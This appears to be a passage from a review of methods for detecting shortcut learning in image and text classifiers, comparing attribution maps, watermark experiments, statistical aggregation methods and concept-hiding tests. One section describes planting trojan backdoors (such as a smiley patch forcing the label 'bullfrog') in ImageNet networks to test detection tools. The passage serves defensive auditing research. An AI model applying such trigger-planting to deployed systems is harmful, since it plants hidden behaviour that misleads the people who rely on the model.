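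A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit can also change other things, and when a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. The measured drop can therefore overstate the effect of a single pattern.

UNMASK also doesn't show whether a model should use a pattern. In a dataset of toxic comments, it confirmed all ten patterns, and the largest drop, 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot". Insults are reasonable evidence of toxicity, although a classifier that relies on them will miss politely worded abuse. On film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", UNMASK confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of the task. But an edit that must preserve the sentiment will often replace one negative word with another,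 so the lack of an effect doesn't rule out that the classifier uses the original word.

The best method for retraining BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading.

None of these experiments used planted cues, so they don't show how many shortcuts UNMASK misses. It recovered word overlap and negation, which researchers already knew from this kind of data and which occur in many examples. A rare cue would be harder to find. For example, an actor's name in 0.3% of reviews would appear in about 15 of the 5,000 examples that UNMASK samples, and seldom twice in the same batch of 40, so GPT-4o would be unlikely to propose it.

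## Watermarks and trojan triggers compared with an edge detector

Nobody planted the best-known shortcut that attribution maps have exposed. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the fine edge patterns in several regions of a picture as a long list of numbers and passes it to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

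The two classifiers' LRP maps looked completely different. In one horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs have a tag like this, which apparently nobody had noticed.

In a later paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues tested the Fisher vector classifier by editing individual photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph once they removed the tag, and it detected a horse when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the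 questions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that explanations let people judge whether a model has learned a valid strategy. The edited photographs show that the classifier relied on the tag. The map drew attention to the corner before anyone suspected it, which is what an auditor needs when the cue is unknown. But one success doesn't show how often a map would highlight a tag that the model ignores. The network's map is a partial check, since it did not highlight the tag and did not change when the tag was removed. However, the two classifiers needed different versions of LRP, so what they had learned may not fully explain the difference between their maps.

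### The same watermark with three different roles

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, supplied the missing comparison. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a pale, translucent watermark with a Q-shaped logo and some text. They trained the same kind of small network on three versions of the data:

- For the shortcut models, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
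- For the balanced models, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the animal.
- For the unexposed models, it never appeared in training.

They repeated this for five random splits of the data, with five random starting points each. The table shows the average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

| Models | Tested with the watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
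|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unexposed | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The shortcut models' AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops being informative, so they clearly rely on it, but only partly. A model that used only the watermark would score 0.80 in the first column and 0.50 in the second.

To measure the heat on the watermark, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution score and averaged over the three colour channels. If $a_i$ is the result for pixel $i$, $W$ the set of $D_w$ pixels that the watermark covers, and $D$ the number of pixels in the image, the relative importance in the watermarked area is

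$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}.$$

A value of 1 means that the area receives the image's average importance per pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means that 24% of the total importance falls on it. The highest possible value is about 8.3.

They computed this for the same test images with and without the watermark. The next table gives the average RIW for cats with the watermark; the values for dogs are slightly lower. Gradient SHAP approximates integrated gradients by random sampling. The $\alpha\beta$ rule of LRP distributes positive and negative contributions separately. The Laplace filter in the last row is a simple edge detector that uses no model.

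| Method | Shortcut models | Balanced models | Unexposed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, $\epsilon$ rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, $\alpha\beta$ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW of 0.99 to 1.24 for cats, regardless of method or training. Adding the watermark to the image therefore changes RIW substantially, while the watermark's role in training has little effect. Clark and colleagues measure these effects with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that each factor explains.

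| Method | Watermark present or absent | Shortcut or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| LRP, $\epsilon$ rule | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| LRP, $\alpha\beta$ rule | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The paper's main result is in the middle column. All five methods put significantly more importance on the watermark for shortcut models than for balanced ones, but the difference explains at most 3% of the variation. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

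### How small is 3%?

The figures in the middle column make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. Half of the images used to calculate them have no watermark, and the difference between images with and without one accounts for most of the variation. Training can therefore account for only a small share, even if it has a clear effect on the watermarked images.

For watermarked cats alone, the difference between shortcut and balanced training would explain about 11% of the variation in RIW for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP with the $\alpha\beta$ rule, as roughly estimated from the published means and standard errors. A random map from the shortcut models would have a higher RIW than one from the balanced models about 69% of the time with integrated gradients and 75% of the time with LRP.

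That is better than the "next to no ability" to tell the two apart that Clark and colleagues describe, but it would not help an auditor much. The scores are averages over five networks, and maps from a single network would vary more. Without a balanced model for comparison, the auditor also couldn't know that 1.72 is normal for a model that doesn't rely on the watermark. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps of clean models also highlighted hospital tags.

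The unexposed models have the highest scores of all, although they had no chance to learn about the watermark. The AUC figures suggest that these scores are not false alarms. The models do worse when the watermark is present, and worst when most of the watermarks are on dogs, so the watermark seems to push their predictions towards "cat". A faithful map should then highlight it. It would be wrong to conclude from such a map that the watermark had been a shortcut in the training data, but the mistake would be in the inference, not the map.

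### A feature that helps without being informative

The heat on the watermark in the balanced models' attribution maps may not be a false alarm either. A feature that carries no information about the label can still improve a model's predictions if the model uses it to correct another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

In an invented example, pixel A lies on the animal, and its brightness is 5 for cats and 7 for dogs. Pixel B lies on a black background. Some images have a watermark, which adds 4 to the brightness of both pixels and is equally common on cats and dogs.

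| Image | Pixel A | Pixel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no watermark | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat with watermark | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog, no watermark | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Dog with watermark | 11 | 4 | 7 |

Pixel B alone doesn't help identify the animal, because it is 0 or 4 equally often for both animals. No cutoff on pixel A alone sorts more than three of the four images correctly. But a model is always right if it computes A − B, which removes the watermark's contribution to pixel A, and answers "dog" when the result is above 6.

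For the dog with the watermark, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 11 to pixel A and −4 to pixel B. In absolute values, 27% of the importance falls on pixel B, a background pixel that is independent of the label. The map is faithful because the model does use pixel B, but an auditor could easily mistake this for a shortcut and try to repair a model that works perfectly.

If she blackened only pixel B in the picture of the cat with the watermark, A − B would rise from 5 to 9 and the model would answer "dog", which would seem to confirm her suspicion. If she removed the watermark from both pixels, A − B would stay at 5. With a real shortcut, removing the whole watermark would change the result.

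Clark and colleagues cite earlier theoretical and experimental work showing that popular attribution methods give importance to suppressors. They didn't verify that their balanced models subtract the watermark. These models have nearly the same AUC with and without it, which would also be true if they had learned to ignore it. Suppression can't be the main reason for the heat in this experiment, because the unexposed models could not have learned the subtraction and still had higher scores.

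### Edges and brightness

Clark and colleagues favour the explanation that the maps highlight whatever is salient in the picture, largely regardless of the model. Their evidence includes the Laplace filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is 0 in an evenly coloured area and large at an edge. For cats with the watermark, the filter's RIW of 1.79 lies between the values that integrated gradients gives for balanced and shortcut models.

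This resemblance alone proves little, because an edge detector and a perfect attribution map would both highlight the watermark in a shortcut model. The balanced models provide stronger evidence against the maps. Their maps also resemble the edge detector's output, even though a model that ignores the watermark should produce a different map.

To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, Clark and colleagues also reversed the usual coding of black as 0 and white as 1, then retrained all the networks. The reversed images contain the same information, the Laplace filter gives the same absolute values, and the networks reached almost the same AUC. If the maps depended only on what the networks had learned or on edges, the watermark should have stood out as before.

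With the reversed code, however, adding the watermark lowered the relative importance of the watermarked area for Gradient SHAP and LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule. The same happened with integrated gradients for the shortcut and balanced models. Only Deconvnet and LRP with the $\alpha\beta$ rule still gave the watermark more importance.

For integrated gradients, the reversal has the same cause as the method's failure to show a black tag under the usual code. With a baseline of zero, a pale pixel with a value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its averaged gradient, but only 10% under the reversed code, where its value is 0.1. The $\epsilon$ and $\alpha\beta$ rules also contain the pixel value as a factor, but the $\alpha\beta$ rule's result did not reverse, so the factor can't explain everything.

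With these methods' default settings, an arbitrary choice about how to store the picture can affect whether a map highlights a watermark that the model relies on. This is a serious problem in practice, but the test mainly shows the effect of multiplying by pixel values and provides less evidence about methods without that step.

### Photographs that are too dark or too bright

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues planted lightness as a cue, which has no edges or location. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. For the shortcut models, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. For the balanced models, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. They trained a third group of models only on photographs with normal lightness.

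The shortcut was stronger than the watermark. The shortcut models had an AUC of 0.968 on data like their training data and 0.643 on balanced data. A method that reveals the shortcut should give the lightness channel more importance in these models, for both dark and bright photographs.

Four of the five methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright photographs and less in dark ones, for all three groups of models. Brightening a photograph raises its lightness values, so multiplication by pixel values is again an obvious explanation. The exception, Deconvnet, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright photographs than in normal ones for the shortcut models, and showed no such difference for the other two groups. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that Deconvnet's behaviour is what a method should show.

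### What the watermark experiment leaves open

Taking absolute values discards information that might have separated the models. The watermark should consistently count towards "dog" in a shortcut model, while in a balanced model it should sometimes count for "dog" and sometimes against it, or its positive and negative scores should roughly cancel. RIW is the same for a watermark whose pixels all score +1 as for one whose pixels alternate between +1 and −1. An auditor could have seen a difference that the study didn't measure by looking at a signed map, which uses different colours for evidence for and against a class.

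The choice of methods also limits the result. The study left out the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. Clark and colleagues deliberately used default settings, because an auditor has no known answers to tune them against. They describe their LRP settings as the ones that highlighted the watermark in the horse study. But the map that highlighted the watermark came from the Fisher vector classifier, using a version of LRP adapted to it. The $\alpha\beta$ settings were used for the neural network, whose map did not highlight it.

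All the networks in the watermark experiment shared a small architecture with three convolutional layers, and the shortcut was partial. A model that relied entirely on the watermark might have produced a much higher RIW. Clark and colleagues didn't measure how much importance fell on the cats and dogs, and they concede that it could have been as much as fell on the watermark, or more. The animal probably mattered more than the watermark in most of the shortcut models' decisions, and a good map would have shown that.

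They first write that their results rule out every explanation except salience and other uncontrolled properties of the images, but later that they can't completely dismiss the watermark's information value and novelty. The later statement fits their numbers better. Their call to re-examine earlier successes is reasonable, but the finding that the horse classifier relies on the tag would still hold, because the edited photographs show this without any map.

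### A white square in the corner

A small exercise in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests some of the missing conditions, using a complete shortcut, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM. The book is a set of lecture notes that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, so the exercise is a classroom demonstration rather than a research result.

The networks were trained to tell cats from cars in tiny photographs, with 300 training images per class. For one network, every car in the training set had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on those without it. An ordinary network scored 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it. The exercise then measured how often the hottest point of the attribution map fell inside the square.

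| Network and test images | Gradient map (%) | Grad-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, marker present | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut network, marker present | 96 | 100 |
| Shortcut network, marker absent | 56 | 92 |

Both methods separate the two networks almost perfectly here, with no false alarms, even though a white square has conspicuous edges. This may be partly because the measure is different. A watermark can receive twice the average importance without containing the map's highest value, so a reader who looks only for the peak may raise fewer false alarms than we would expect from RIW. The marker was also a much stronger cue than the watermark, and the gradient map doesn't multiply by pixel values.

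In the last row, unusually, the maps highlight the corner even when it is empty. With only two classes and a marker in a fixed place, an empty corner is evidence for "cat", and turning it white would change the answer. In the hand radiographs, by contrast, a model still had four other classes to tell apart when there was no tag. The watermark experiment also had two classes and a fixed position, yet its shortcut models gave the empty area hardly more importance than average. Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's better score to its smoothing over a whole feature map, but doesn't test this and reports only one network of each kind.

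### Sixteen methods and a hidden trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used much larger networks and a different kind of planted cue, the trojan. A trojan is a rule that someone hides in a network so that a rare trigger produces a particular wrong answer. The team planted twelve in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One of these made the network label any picture with a smiley emoji on it "bullfrog".

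| Kind of trigger | Examples | How often it worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98 |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100 |
| Object already in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43 |

Each patch or style appeared in only about one in 3,000 training images. Ordinary test data wouldn't contain the trigger, so an auditor would have no images whose attribution maps could reveal it. To test attribution methods, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by using 100 images that contained a patch.

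Casper and colleagues computed maps with 16 methods for the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured each map's correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did the same with a simple edge detector. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient map, LIME and three other methods were slightly better on average. They don't name integrated gradients, LRP or guided backpropagation among the methods that did better. They report the correlations only in a chart.

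These networks respond to the patch more than nine times out of ten, so partial reliance on it can't explain why the maps match the mask poorly. The mask itself may be part of the reason. It marks the whole 64 by 64 pixel patch as correct, but the network may recognise the emoji by its eyes and mouth alone. A map that highlighted just a tenth of the patch, and nothing outside it, would have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the mask. Occlusion suits this measure because it covers whole blocks of the picture and so produces solid areas. It is still a sensible choice for cues of this size. In the husky and wolf experiment of Colin and colleagues, only Grad-CAM helped people more.

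The edge detector shows how well one can do using only the edges in the image. It doesn't show what the same attribution method would highlight if the network ignored the patch, so it also can't replace a clean network. A method could beat the edge detector and still highlight patches in every network, including those that ignore them.

### Guessing the trigger from generated pictures

Casper and colleagues used feature synthesis to look for triggers without any images that contain them. Feature synthesis generates pictures that push a network towards a chosen class. One approach adjusts an image generator's internal values until the patch it draws, pasted into various photographs, makes the network classify them as "bullfrog". If the network has learned to associate smileys with bullfrogs, the patch may come to look like a smiley. A new method, SNAFUE, also searches a large collection of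 real photographs for pieces that affect the network in the same way as the generated patches.

The researchers tested nine such tools on 1,000 people, split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each of the twelve trojans, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

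No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. If everyone either recognised the trigger or guessed blindly, a score of 50% would mean about 43% recognised it. People did best with the pictures from all nine tools together, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for the style triggers. Like the blurred backgrounds in the radiographs, a style is spread over the whole picture and has no outline to recognise.

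Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis does "more with less" than attribution, since it needs no images with the trigger. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people judged the synthesised pictures, while the maps were scored by correlation. A person might well notice a smiley in a map even if the map correlates poorly with a solid square.

The multiple-choice surveys were also easier than an audit. Participants chose from a list that contained the answer, and the tools were given the trojan's target class. An auditor would have to generate and inspect pictures for all 1,000 classes, most of which have no trojan. The surveys contained no pictures from such classes, so they don't show how often people would think they saw a trigger where there was none.

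## Combining maps over a whole dataset

In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps of shortcut models assigned only slightly more importance to the watermark than the maps of balanced models did. Random variation between images can hide such a small difference in a single map, but averaging many maps removes much of that variation.

Suppose that a shortcut model gives the cue a score that is on average 0.2 higher than a clean model does, and that individual scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. For $n$ independent maps, the signal-to-noise ratio is

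$$\frac{0.2}{1/\sqrt{n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n},$$

which is 0.2 for one map and 4 for 400 maps. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single map from the shortcut model has the higher score only about 56% of the time. An average of 400 maps has the higher score 99.8% of the time.

However, maps of the same model are not fully independent, because they share a training run. If a tenth of the variance comes from the training run and the rest from the images, averaging 400 maps raises the ratio only to 0.63, and adding more images hardly increases it. Raising it further would require several models of each kind, and an auditor usually has only one.

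Averaging also preserves whatever is the same in every map. In the balanced models' maps, the watermark had about 1.7 times the average importance per pixel. That figure was already an average over many images, so using more images would only have made the estimate more precise.

A cue that moves causes the opposite problem. If a watermark appears equally often in each of the four corners, the average map spreads the attribution across all four. The difference of 0.2 becomes 0.05 in each corner, and reaching a ratio of 4 takes 6,400 maps instead of 400.

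### A covariance for every pixel

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (IGC) uses the labels to combine the maps. Let $y$ be 1 for images of the class in question and 0 for all others. With a fixed baseline $x'$, the integrated gradients of an image add up to the change in the model's output, so

$$F(x) = F(x') + \sum_i IG_i(x).$$

The term $F(x')$ is the same for every image and therefore has no covariance with the label. Dividing the remaining covariances by the standard deviations of the output and the label gives the correlation between them:

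$$\rho_{F,y} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(F(x), y\big)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y} = \sum_i \underbrace{\frac{\text{Cov}\big(IG_i(x), y\big)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y}}_{\text{IGC of pixel } i}.$$

The paper's own derivation is slightly more general because it averages over baselines drawn at random from the dataset (32 in the experiments). The baseline output is still a constant that drops out. Because the scores add up to the model's correlation with the label, the score of any region is the sum of its pixels' scores.

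Judging from the formula, a watermark unrelated to the label should largely cancel out, though the paper does not test this. Suppose a made-up model computes $F = 2a + w$, where $a$ is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and $w$ is 1 if there is a watermark. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign $2a$ to the animal and $w$ to the watermark.

| | Average map | IGC, watermark on half of each class | IGC, watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats |
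|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Watermark | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The average map puts a third of its heat on the watermark in both datasets. IGC gives the watermark a score of 0 when the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs. For the same reason, IGC would give 0 to a suppressor like the background pixel in the earlier example, which helps the model only by correcting another pixel.

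But all three columns describe the same model, with the same reliance on the watermark. An auditor who computed IGC on balanced data would miss a shortcut that she could see on data resembling the training set. IGC measures what contributes to the correlation in a particular dataset, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores the watermark.

The cancellation would also be less exact in a real network, because the integrated gradients of the watermark's pixels depend on the rest of the image. They may be larger on average for dogs than for cats, even if the watermark is equally common on both.

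The paper's experiments have other aims. Two of them use brain scans of eight people who looked at more than 70,000 different photographs between them. In the first, a network predicted a photograph's contrast from activity in the viewer's visual cortex, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual contrast. The IGC scores were strongly positive in the first visual area, V1, and negative in the next three. The paper interprets the negative scores in V2 and V3 as correcting overestimates from V1, which would make them similar to suppressors.

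In the second experiment, a network predicted brain activity from the photographs. IGC showed which part of the picture each of four selected points in V1 responded to. These regions roughly matched those found by the standard method but did not overlap with them completely.

The third experiment used handwritten digits, which a network recognised with over 99% accuracy. Integrated gradients for single images of a 4 tended to highlight the gap between its upper strokes, but the exact place varied slightly between images. IGC combined these into one map for each digit. Some of the highest scores were outside the strokes, such as in the empty centre of a 0. This makes sense because ink there would indicate a different digit, but a reader who expected high scores on the strokes might suspect a fault.

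This visual contrast is the paper's only comparison with plain integrated gradients. The paper reports no test with planted shortcuts or human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether IGC would help anyone find a shortcut. The method also requires the relevant information to stay in the same place, unlike the paper's example of a cat, which can be anywhere in a photograph. IGC might therefore suit a tag that is always in the same corner of a radiograph, but someone would still have to recognise the highlighted corner as a tag and know that it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

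### Rank profiles from three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces a method called OSCAR, which adds a statistical test. It is meant for cues that people may not be able to see, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. The auditor needs three models:

- The test model, which she wants to check.
- A baseline model for the same task, trained on data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced across the labels.
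- An attribute model, trained on the balanced images to predict the attribute itself, such as sex.

OSCAR divides each attribution map into blocks, averages the scores in each block and ranks the blocks from most to least important. The median rank of each block over all test images gives one rank profile per model. OSCAR then checks whether the test model resembles the attribute model in ways that the baseline model does not explain.

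An invented example with four blocks of a face shows the calculation. The test model predicts hair colour and the attribute is gender.

| Block | Baseline rank | Attribute rank | Test rank | Attribute residual | Test residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Forehead | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The residuals are what remains after a linear regression on the baseline ranks. Both models rank the jaw much higher than the baseline ranks predict. The correlation between the two columns of residuals, called the partial correlation, is 0.80, and the jaw accounts for about three quarters of it. OSCAR maps each region's contribution to show where the suspected shortcut lies.

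To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the blocks 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles correlate as strongly. It also resamples the test images to obtain a confidence interval.

The researchers created the shortcuts by selecting the training data, not by pasting anything into the images. For example, they trained the hair-colour model on 4,975 images of blond women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, 25 of blond men and 25 of women with other hair colours. The table gives the partial correlations for different ways of dividing the images into blocks.

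| Images and label | Attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

These high values are not very surprising. In the face data, hair colour and gender matched in 99.5% of the training images, so the test model and the attribute model learned from almost the same labels. The results for weaker associations are more informative. As the researchers raised the share of mismatched images in steps to 40%, the partial correlation fell to around zero on the X-rays and below zero on the faces, and accuracy in the worst-affected group rose.

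The paper takes the negative values as a sign that the gender cues in faces are confined to particular places, but the values could also come from noise. As the test model's training data become more like the baseline model's, the two rank profiles should also become more alike, leaving only small residuals. A correlation ignores the size of the residuals, so it could be strong even if they are only noise.

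The shuffling test probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats all blocks of a map as interchangeable. The researchers made most of their maps with Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps are stretched, so neighbouring blocks share much of their information. The correlations did remain fairly stable when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points.

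The strongest evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions comes from an intervention. The researchers reduced the weight of features from regions it linked to gender and increased the weight of those linked to hair colour. For the ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75%. When they applied the weights to the wrong regions, it averaged 21%. The gain was smaller for the InceptionV3, from 17% to 38%, compared with 27% for the misplaced weights. The intervention made little difference on the X-rays, perhaps because the cues are spread over the whole image or because fluid can appear in different places.

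To use OSCAR, an auditor must already suspect a specific attribute and have labels for it. With those labels, she could also check directly whether the model does worse on blond men than on blond women, which is how the researchers confirmed that their models had a shortcut. OSCAR mainly helps her locate the cue. It also requires images that line up with one another, as cropped faces and X-rays roughly do.

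The auditor must still work out why the location matters. A model might rely on the jaw because of gender or because long hair falls there, and the rank of a block doesn't show which. The paper therefore describes its results as correlational evidence and doesn't assume that the baseline model is free of shortcuts.

### Named segments for cues that move

A different way to combine maps is by content instead of position. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) propose Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation program first finds the parts of each image that match a list of names, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table then records the average attribution in each segment,

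$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} M_i,$$

where $S_k$ is the set of pixels in segment $k$ and $M$ is the attribution map. If the map has negative scores, the method takes the absolute value of this average, so a segment in which positive and negative scores cancel gets a low value. It then ranks the segments in each image and averages the results over all images. A watermark counts as the same segment in whichever corner it appears.

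To test the method on a rare cue, Hinns and Martens took photographs of horses and zebras and pasted a watermark into a random corner of some of the zebra images. They trained several networks, each with a different share of the zebra images watermarked, and computed LRP maps. The watermark stood out clearly in the table once it was in 15% of the zebra images, or about 7.5% of all the training images.

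They compared this with the change in accuracy between test images without watermarks and the same images with watermarks added to the zebras. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share of watermarked zebras passed 25%. Beyond that, the accuracy gap between the two versions grew from 3.6% to 50%, while the watermark's average rank among the twelve segments improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. In the most extreme case, the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

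Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables reveal shortcuts that accuracy misses. But their accuracy test was undemanding, because a watermark on a zebra pushes the network towards the right answer and can't improve accuracy much if the network already recognises most zebras. Pasting the watermark onto horses, as in the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used, would probably have exposed the shortcut earlier.

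The result also needs a comparison with networks that don't rely on the watermark, since their maps may highlight it too. The networks trained with few or no watermarked zebras provide this comparison. The watermark's rank improved as the share of watermarked zebras rose, so the table evidently reflects some of what the networks learned. But the text describes only one network for each share, so some of the change between shares could be due to chance.

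The main limitation is the list of names. For ordinary animal photographs, the researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts and then edited its suggestions. For the watermark test, they replaced "neck" with "watermark", so they specified the shortcut in advance. The segmentation program can also choose segments without a list, but this test doesn't show whether it would pick out the watermark that way. Some shortcuts, such as a blur over the whole background or the noise of a particular scanner, have no segment of their own.

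The choice of names affects the results in other ways too. The tables average over pixels, so a small segment with a few intense scores can outrank a large one that contributes more in total. The maps also tended to give the highest scores to the edges of segments, which fits the concern that maps partly trace outlines, so the researchers enlarged every segment by two pixels.

A second experiment used photographs of six human activities in typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls and fishing by the water. It compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on some photographs of the activities in unusual settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person was more important in the second network's maps, and rocks and water were generally less important. Even so, the person was the most important segment in only one of the six tables. Readers must judge for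 themselves whether that is a fault, since it depends on how much a classifier of diving should rely on water.

### Clusters of similar maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in their paper on Clever Hans strategies. SpRAy computes LRP maps for many images and clusters similar ones. It needs neither a suspected attribute nor a list of names. If the classifier relies on the copyright tag in some horse photographs, for example, the maps of those photographs should form their own cluster. A person can then look at a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of maps.

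Clustering the maps preserves a pattern that averaging them all would dilute. If a tag appears in a fifth of the horse photographs, its attribution falls to a fifth of its original strength in an average over all the horses, but stays nearly the same in an average over the tag's own cluster.

Like averaging, SpRAy has difficulty with cues whose position varies between images, because it compares maps by position. Two maps that highlight the same watermark in opposite corners don't overlap. Hinns and Martens argue that SpRAy would therefore split such a watermark into several clusters, although they don't test this. A person might still notice that all the clusters contain a watermark, but each cluster would be smaller and easier to overlook.

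The person also has to decide which clusters matter. Photographs taken from the front and from the side would probably form separate clusters even if the classifier used no shortcut, since the animal occupies different parts of the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* points out that SpRAy doesn't provide a statistical test over the dataset. The person therefore still has to check a suspicious cluster by editing some of its photographs.

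### Hiding a concept in many images

*Hide and Seek* averages the effects of interventions instead of attribution maps. A user names a concept, such as "smiling", and a model that compares images with text finds the 50 images that match it best. The same model identifies the patches of each image where the concept appears, typically about 7% of them. The method then covers these patches and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If $x_j$ is an image and $\tilde{x}_j$ the same image with the concept hidden, the score is

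$$\text{Attr}(c) = \frac{1}{s_c} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[F(x_j) - F(\tilde{x}_j)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of images and $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes.

The method can cover the patches in seven ways, including blurring them, filling them with black, and changing only their colours. For each image, it uses the one that best removes the concept, as measured by the image and text model. This may reduce the usual problem that a black patch is itself an unusual input for a classifier.

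To get known answers, the researchers took images in which people or a segmentation program had outlined each concept, blacked out those areas and recorded the change in output. The table shows the rank correlation between these answers and the scores from three methods. PCBM trains a simple substitute model on named concepts and uses its weights as scores. The PCBM figures are for the version that uses the same image and text model as *Hide and Seek*.

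| Images and network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| Faces, vision transformer | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Faces, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| Everyday scenes, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.163 |
| Everyday scenes, vision transformer | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| Everyday scenes, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

The method in *Hide and Seek* did best in every row, but it had an advantage because it measures the effect of covering a concept, as the answer key does, whereas TCAV measures sensitivity to a small change inside the network. *Hide and Seek* acknowledges that this resemblance to the answer key could inflate its scores and adds a separate experiment to address the objection. Even with this advantage, the method's correlations for everyday scenes are modest, so an individual concept could easily be far from its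 correct place in the ranking.

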